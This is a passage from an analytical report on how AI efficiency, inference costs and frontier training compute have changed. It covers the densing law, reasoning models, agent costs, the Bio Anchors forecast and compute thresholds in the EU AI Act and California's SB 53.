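2. They fit a formula for how the models' loss on benchmark answers depends on parameters and training tokens.
3. They use larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score.
4. They work backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

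The original estimate used 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months from February 2023, so the parameters needed for a given score fell about 12-fold a year. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarizes a later estimate, covering the period to April 2025, in which density doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about 11-fold a year. For dense models that write answers of the same length, inference compute would fall as fast as the parameter count.

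Much of this fall doesn't require better methods, because developers can train a small model for longer. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens reaches about the same loss as Chinchilla, which is seven times as large. The smaller model uses a seventh of the compute per generated token but takes about 1.5 times as much compute to train. Developers have made this trade on a large scale. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data.

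Because the reference model is always trained on a trillion tokens, the calculated density of a model trained on far more text can grow without limit. The reference models are also small, so estimating an effective size of tens of billions of parameters for a recent model requires extending the fitted curve far beyond them.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their measure. Some developers include benchmark-like questions in pretraining, which makes their models look denser than they are. Counting parameters also ignores how much text a model generates, and the team suggests using inference FLOPs instead in future versions.

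Some abilities, such as recalling obscure facts, still take about as many parameters as before. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 questions about facts that they can't work out by reasoning, from well-known ones to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), where the densing law would predict 1.29. Earlier studies suggest that accuracy rose so little because a network can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

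Li says this falsifies the densing law, but accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions. Both results can be right, since the law describes scores on a different set of benchmarks. In mixtures of experts, Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did, so this architecture can reduce the FLOPs a factual answer takes even if each parameter stores no more facts than before.

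### From prices to FLOPs

Companies that keep their models' sizes secret still publish prices. A rough formula for the price of an answer is

$$\text{price} = \frac{F}{u} \times h \times m,$$

where $F$ is the FLOPs the answer takes, $u$ is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the provider achieves, $h$ is the cost of a FLOP at peak speed and $m$ is the markup. Prices can fall a long way while $F$ stays the same. Newer chips lower $h$, and competition lowers $m$.

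Batching, or answering many users at once, raises $u$. A chip that generates text for one user spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. If it serves a hundred users together, it can read each parameter once for all of them. Each answer costs much less, although it takes the same number of FLOPs. Outsiders can't see how large a provider's batches are, and Li notes that estimates of model size based on prices and speeds can be wrong by more than a factor of two for such reasons.

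Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest price for performance at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from \$20 per million tokens in December 2022 to \$0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop. Their trend in density would account for about a 67-fold drop over those 20 months. They credit much of the difference to faster software for running the models.

Prices per token also don't account for how many tokens an answer takes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on that result because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually sensitive to training aimed at benchmarks.

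Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, deal with answer length by calculating what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price at the time, taking old prices from archived web pages. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t,$$

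where $t$ is time and the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

They looked separately at open models to remove the effect of markups. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so no provider can charge much more than its costs for long. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The figures below are yearly factors with 90% intervals. AIME is a set of competition math problems.

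| Models included | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the price-performance frontier | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Open models on the frontier | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Open models on the frontier, without hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| All open models, without hardware gains | 0.85× (0.43–1.7) | 1.9× (0.96–3.6) |

The threefold figure comes from the third row and depends heavily on including only models that were cheaper or better than earlier ones. This selection itself produces some of the fall, and the data for all open models are consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues defend the selection because it contains the models a cost-conscious user would choose, and because the developers of other models may have been aiming for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't test. That seems reasonable, but it means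 the threefold figure is an estimate for the best available option, not for models in general.

The hardware adjustment is also slightly too large, though this matters much less. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means costs fall 23%. With that figure, the remaining decline would be about 3.5-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. Their method also doesn't remove the savings from batching or faster software, so FLOPs per answer probably fell by less than threefold a year.

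Architecture may explain part of the fall. Among open models, mixtures of experts made up much of the price-performance frontier at medium and high scores, while dense models were the better choice only at the lowest scores. But the mixtures of experts were often newer and had better data and training, so Gundlach and colleagues don't attribute the difference to architecture.

Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold figure and argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. He doesn't measure this effect. Prices for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest, which fits his explanation because a developer trying to match a recent high score has a strong new model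 to distill from. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest distillation as a possible reason for the difference, along with mixtures of experts.

Xiao and colleagues compared several models that developers had made by distilling or pruning larger ones, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the model it came from. This comparison doesn't test Byrnes's explanation, although it seems to count against it. The explanation requires a student to be better than a model of the same size that had no teacher, but not to be denser than its own teacher.

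If Byrnes is right, inference still takes less compute, because the teacher model isn't used to answer users. But the reduction would come mostly from training data, and it would probably slow if the largest models stopped improving.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models need less training compute to reach a given score, but more inference compute.

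Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much training compute reasoning models save. It fits a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate is tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

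The range is wide because there were few models to compare and the companies hadn't confirmed which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The benefit varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

Suppose a developer has a model like Chinchilla that answers in 500 tokens. The developer could get better answers either by pretraining a larger model with ten times the compute, or by training the existing model to reason and letting it write 20 times as much. If Ho and Berg's central estimate is right, the two models would score about the same.

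| | Larger pretraining run | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute per answer (FLOP) | $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ |

The reasoning model takes about an eighth of the training compute but more than six times as much compute for each answer, so in this example a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes each answer less efficient. After about 4.4 billion answers, the reasoning model would have used more compute in total, which would take about six weeks for a service that gives 100 million answers a day. A developer might still choose reasoning, since there may not be enough text for a much larger pretraining run, and users can turn long reasoning off for easy questions.

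Ho and Berg also tried to separate the benefit of reasoning training from the benefit of writing more. They assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended reasoning was about as large as the further improvement from turning it on, so they credited about half of the total improvement to the training and half to writing more.

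In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the same models and reached a different answer. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the apparent gain from better training came from more inference. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and compared the older model's score with the line's value at the same number of tokens.

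| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's method is better for finding the gain per FLOP because it compares answers of equal length. The AIME figure is the least reliable, since the older model scored close to zero, where a straight-line fit can't be right. The shares also don't separate the contributions of training and inference, because the older model hadn't learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Most of the gain from longer answers therefore depended on training too.

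In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer answers, and that its benefits at a fixed answer length are too small to drive AI progress. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the improvement from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that the slope for reinforcement learning comes from a few data points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers. One published experiment at a smaller scale also found that better methods can make the slope much steeper.

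Newer models can reach the same score with far fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. If the higher price reflects a larger model, FLOPs also fell about threefold.

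Epoch AI estimates that the cost of an answer of fixed quality falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models tend to do better on them than on other work. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developers train it. Still, the FrontierMath result is important evidence that each FLOP now yields a better answer, because it compares two reasoning models at the same score and counts every token, and the later model was more efficient.

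### Are answers at the frontier getting more expensive?

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The best models have also improved faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that they have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

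If most of this progress depended on spending more on each answer, it would eventually become too expensive to continue. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this dependence by comparing how fast record scores and price-adjusted scores improved. Record scores improved 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, but only 14% faster on AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more with math and software, without necessarily making answers longer. Each set of records contains only five to seven models, so these percentages are rough.

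The sharper dispute is about AI agents, which work through long tasks by writing, running programs and reading the results. Their time horizons have grown exponentially. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether their hourly costs had too. He defines hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task would take a person.

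Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. For each model, he marked a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point" where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, the models cost from \$0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to \$40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, while the human engineers cost \$120 an hour. The models cost much more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 rose from about \$13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to \$120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached \$350.

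Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of the growth in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending. He adds that the chart covers few models, and that OpenAI's newer models, which contribute most to the trend, may look several times too expensive because METR estimated their costs from the price of o1.

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) that a rising cost per task makes AI progress unsustainable only if the progress depends on that cost rising as a share of what a person would charge. An eight-hour task takes a person about eight times as much work as a one-hour task, and it should take an AI system more work too. If an agent that used to do \$100 of human work for \$3 now does \$1,000 of human work for \$30,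 its answers cost ten times as much but still 3% of what a person would charge.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost, though he thought some results, such as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on much more inference. His charts illustrated the idea with invented data. A reader commented on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that, even on those charts, the sweet spots could become more expensive per hour. Another reader of Redwood Research's post proposed testing this directly by checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

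METR's records of individual runs allow a version of this test, and the results support Greenblatt's view. When models succeed at tasks near their 50% horizon, they typically cost around 3% of what a human would, and this share shows no upward trend across successive models. Limiting the budget also hardly slows progress. Time horizons have doubled about every three months even when each task may cost at most 1/32 of what a person would charge.

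The records also suggest why Ord's hourly costs are so high. METR's chart shows the spending limit per task, and a model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than that horizon. The limit has to be high enough to cover those longer tasks, but Ord divides it by the horizon length. GPT-5 spent a median of \$1.29 when it succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, but it needed a limit of more than \$10 to reach a horizon in that range.

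The 3% figure is biased because it counts only successes, and a model is more likely to succeed at the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raises the typical cost for several reasoning models, but there is still no clear upward trend. The dollar amounts are approximate because most records give only the total number of tokens, without separating those the model read from those it wrote.

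The FLOPs per task can rise even if an agent's cost remains a steady share of the human cost. If performance per dollar improves 30% a year, an agent can use 30% more compute for each hour of human work without becoming more expensive. If time horizons also double every three months, tasks at the edge of a model's ability become 16 times longer in a year. Together, these trends would raise the compute for such a task about 20-fold a year, nearly all of it because the tasks get longer.

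## Why frontier compute rises while compute at a fixed score falls

The compute needed to reach a fixed score can fall while frontier training compute rises, because somebody has already reached that score, whereas frontier training aims for results that nobody has reached yet.

Suppose that today's best model took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, that better methods cut the compute needed for any given score threefold each year, and that the largest training run grows fourfold each year. Both rates are round numbers within the range of published estimates.

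| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute to match today's best score (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 |
| 1 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 12 |
| 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 144 |
| 3 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 1,728 |

After three years, the largest run uses about 1,700 times as much compute as a run that only matches today's best model. This ratio equals the growth in effective compute:

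$$4^3 \times 3^3 = 12^3 = 1{,}728.$$

The largest run uses 64 times as much compute as today's, and better methods make each FLOP as effective as 27 FLOP are today. Matching the resulting model with today's methods would take $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. On the illustrative curve for GPQA Diamond, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the best score would rise by about 39 points, 22 from the larger run and 17 from better methods.

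This calculation treats the two rates as independent, which isn't right if some gains depend on scale.

### How fast the largest training runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page last updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The often-quoted figure of 4.1-fold a year comes from an Epoch AI analysis of "notable" models released up to May 2024, which include highly cited, record-setting and widely used systems of all sizes.

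| Models | Period | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

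Language models grew unusually fast before 2020 because they started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. The 4.2-fold figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them would lower the figure to 3.3.

We can check the fivefold trend against individual training runs. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The record therefore grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. It then stood for a year, whereas fivefold growth would have produced a run of about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The average since 2020 may therefore describe the most recent year poorly, although companies may have trained larger models without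 publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

Developers have increased training compute by using more and better chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, but argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

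A simplified calculation shows why faster progress in efficiency makes long runs less attractive. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose its chips and methods when training begins. Starting $T$ years before that date gives more time to train but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at rate $g$, effective compute is proportional to

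$$T e^{-gT},$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. With threefold better methods and 1.49 times as much chip performance per dollar each year, $g$ is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. A developer that started earlier would do worse than one that waited.

The supply of chips also limits growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will use a growing share of the world's chips. The leading companies have been able to expand faster than the world total because they use only part of it, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching \$1 trillion a year.

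### One training run and a company's total compute

A company's total compute can grow quickly without any increase in the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI used this capacity to train the models it released, run experiments and answer users. Answering users took about half of it in 2025.

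The final training run is often a small part of a developer's total compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and \$1.8 billion on inference. It also estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at \$1.50 to \$3 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips running for 125 days at \$2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost \$420 million, or about 8% of the research and training budget. Most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

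The largest data centers could support much larger training runs than any we know of. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP each, that is roughly $4.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a month, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. But a company could also use the site to run thousands of experiments or to serve its users.

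### Why developers use the savings to build better models

When methods become three times as efficient, a developer could train an equally good model with a third of the compute. Whether it makes sense to use more compute instead depends on how quickly a model's value rises with its ability. Suppose the value is $(eC)^a$, where $C$ is training compute, $e$ is the efficiency gain and $a$ is between 0 and 1. If each FLOP has a fixed price, the most profitable amount of compute is proportional to

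$$e^{\,a/(1-a)}.$$

A threefold efficiency gain makes it worth training with three times as much compute if $a = 0.5$, but only about a third more if $a = 0.2$. If value rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, as many benchmark scores do, better efficiency gives no reason to use more compute. Efficiency gains therefore make larger runs worthwhile only if the value of better models rises faster than their scores.

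*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a language model is of little use until it can write coherent sentences, after which it can power a chatbot. Being slightly better can also be very valuable when competitors divide a fixed prize, as in algorithmic trading or a lawsuit. In other areas, further improvement hardly matters. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so developers have more reason to make them cheaper than to make them better.

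Competition pushes AI companies in the same direction. Epoch AI argues that rivals catch up too quickly for a company to keep a market advantage by staying at a fixed level of capability. In the example at the start of this section, a developer could train the best model of year 1 with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or wait a year and match it with $1.3 \times 10^{24}$. Waiting saves two-thirds of the compute, but by then the leading competitor's model has 12 times as much effective compute as the developer's.

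A method that reaches a given score with less compute may not exist until someone has reached that score with more. Later developers can distill the first model, and even if they don't, they know the score is possible.

### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Continuing that trend would have required about $10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

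Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better methods for the stages after pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards. New techniques for training reasoning models then made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with approximate costs:

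| | Pretraining | Later training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | \$200 million | \$2 million | \$202 million |
| With reasoning training | \$20 million | \$2 million | \$22 million |

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result would presumably have been better still, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and suitable training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

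OpenAI's total compute grew even though the final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and training grew from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected this break in the pattern to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. Tripling it from there would double total training compute, so further progress from reasoning training would require larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no reliable public estimate of its training compute.

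GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider trend. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which implies growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. The compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year over roughly the same period, but those runs didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the largest training runs have grown rapidly than that the most capable models have needed rapidly increasing training compute.

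### Who can afford a capability and who reaches it first

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* lets more people and companies train a model of a given ability, because training one costs less. The *performance effect* lets everyone train a better model with the same budget, including those who already had the best one. They measure efficiency in dollars, so their measure also counts savings from cheaper hardware. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than \$1,000 in 2017 and about \$5 in 2021.

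The table below shows how many years would pass before a leading AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each on a fixed budget, could train a model with a new capability that takes $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP today.

| Training budget (FLOP) | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| $10^{23}$ | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| $10^{21}$ | 9.4 years | 4.5 years |

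The leading company reaches a given score first at either rate, and the smaller company follows two to four years later. By then, the leader can train much better models.

Pilz and colleagues think real conditions favor the leaders even more. Large companies have increased their budgets faster than others, and they keep many of their best methods secret. But smaller developers don't always have to train their own models. They can pay to use a leading one, download one with published parameters, or even steal one.

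Recent gaps have been much shorter than those in the table. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If methods improve threefold a year, better methods alone would make up for only a 1.8-fold difference in compute over that time, or a 3.5-fold difference if they improve tenfold a year. The developers of open models may therefore have had nearly as much compute as the leaders, or have learned from the leaders' models.

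Small developers could also catch up because of diminishing returns. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the performance of the best models as each extra dollar brings less improvement. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible part of the loss shrinks as $C^{-0.154}$ when parameters and data are balanced. A developer with a fixed budget, whose methods become three times as efficient each year, would therefore cut its reducible loss by about 16% a year. The leader's reducible loss can't fall below zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink, however fast the leader's budget grows.

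The same developer falls further behind on a scale like Epoch AI's, where capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, its lead widens by the same number of points every year. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether small differences in loss still produce useful differences in ability. Even if they mostly don't, the leader may keep an advantage in direct competition.

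The two effects leave a period when only a few large developers have dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use that time to learn about the danger and prepare for these capabilities to spread. The large developers' stronger models might help, for example by finding security flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This won't work everywhere, because a model that can design a toxin may be more useful to an attacker than a better model is to someone looking for a cure.

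### How one efficiency assumption changed a forecast

The most influential forecast to combine these trends was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra. She asked when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train "transformative" AI, a model with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then projected how fast spending would grow, compute would get cheaper and methods would improve.

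According to Epoch AI's summary, her main assumptions were that spending would double every two years after 2025, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and the efficiency of methods would double every two to three years. Her estimates of the compute required ranged from about $10^{28}$ FLOP, based on the brain's activity up to age 32, to $10^{41}$, based on all the brain activity in evolutionary history. Her median date was about 2050.

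A simplified version shows how much depends on efficiency. Take one of her middle estimates, $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, and start with GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ in 2020. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of $10^{11}$. If spending, compute per dollar and efficiency grow by yearly factors of $s$, $h$ and $e$, the time this takes is

$$t = \frac{11}{\log_{10}(s\,h\,e)} \text{ years}.$$

With Cotra's assumptions for spending and prices, $s$ is 1.41 and $h$ is 1.32.

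| Assumed growth in efficiency | Yearly factor | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 1.3× | 2048 |
| Doubling every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7× | 2042 |
| Threefold a year | 3× | 2035 |
| Tenfold a year | 10× | 2029 |

The first date is close to Cotra's median partly by luck. This version leaves out the rapid increase in spending that she expected before 2025, which would make the dates earlier, and her limits on how far spending, prices and efficiency could go, which would make them later.

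Cotra started with Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers and then chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can make quick progress on a narrow benchmark by working on it directly, but can't do the same for a transformative model that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any of her other main inputs.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies this as her main error. It uses an estimate that efficiency grew threefold a year and training compute 3.6-fold, for a 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute. The essay also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043. But Crox changed several inputs, and Davidson's model includes AI speeding up research, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the 13-year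 difference.

In the simplified version, compute growth matters about as much as efficiency growth. Raising only efficiency growth to threefold a year moves the date from 2048 to 2035. Raising only compute growth to 3.6-fold a year moves it to 2036, and raising both moves it to 2031. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra because it ignores the increase in spending she expected before 2025.

Cotra's reason for caution also still applies. The threefold figure comes from existing models and benchmarks and has a very wide interval. We don't know whether the compute needed for transformative AI is falling at the same rate. The essay quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticizing the model for treating efficiency as a single number instead of a range. In the table, plausible values for that number move the date by nearly two decades.

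Faster growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to the compute requirement. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates, but by less than one year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

### Fixed compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and developers can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer must then follow stricter rules on systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations,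 including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold.

As training runs grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Models just above a threshold also become more capable each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP in August 2026 will be as capable as one trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

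The EU threshold also misses more of the models that lawmakers had in mind. Matching the abilities of a $10^{25}$ FLOP model from August 2024 would take only about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP two years later, or $10^{23}$ if progress is tenfold a year. By the $6ND$ rule, DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just under the threshold, though the compute for attention and later training could put it over. V4.1-Flash, whose base model roughly matched V4-Pro's, is well below the threshold.

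How lawmakers should adjust the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it about four- or fivefold each year to keep covering only the largest training runs, but lower it by a factor of three to ten each year to keep covering every model with a given dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't do both.

A threshold in dollars has a similar problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of \$100 million in training costs. At recent rates of chip improvement, the same money buys about 49% more compute each year. Such a threshold therefore rises in FLOP, but too slowly to keep up with the largest runs, and it moves even further from a fixed level of ability.

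Specialized models can be dangerous with far less compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with only about $10^{20}$ FLOP, and worry that similar biological tools could help people design weapons. Training compute also doesn't capture the ability a reasoning model gains from using more inference compute.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's list of large models gives an imprecise estimate of $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5. The range of chips and training times in Epoch's cost estimate implies between $9 \times 10^{25}$ and $7 \times 10^{26}$, assuming $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for each chip and 30 to 50% utilization. GPT-4.5 could be above or below California's threshold. A reporting requirement would help, because the developer knows the real figure, but regulators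 would still have to decide which compute counts. The AI Act's introductory text includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which covers part of the compute that analysts usually omit when a model learns from a larger one.

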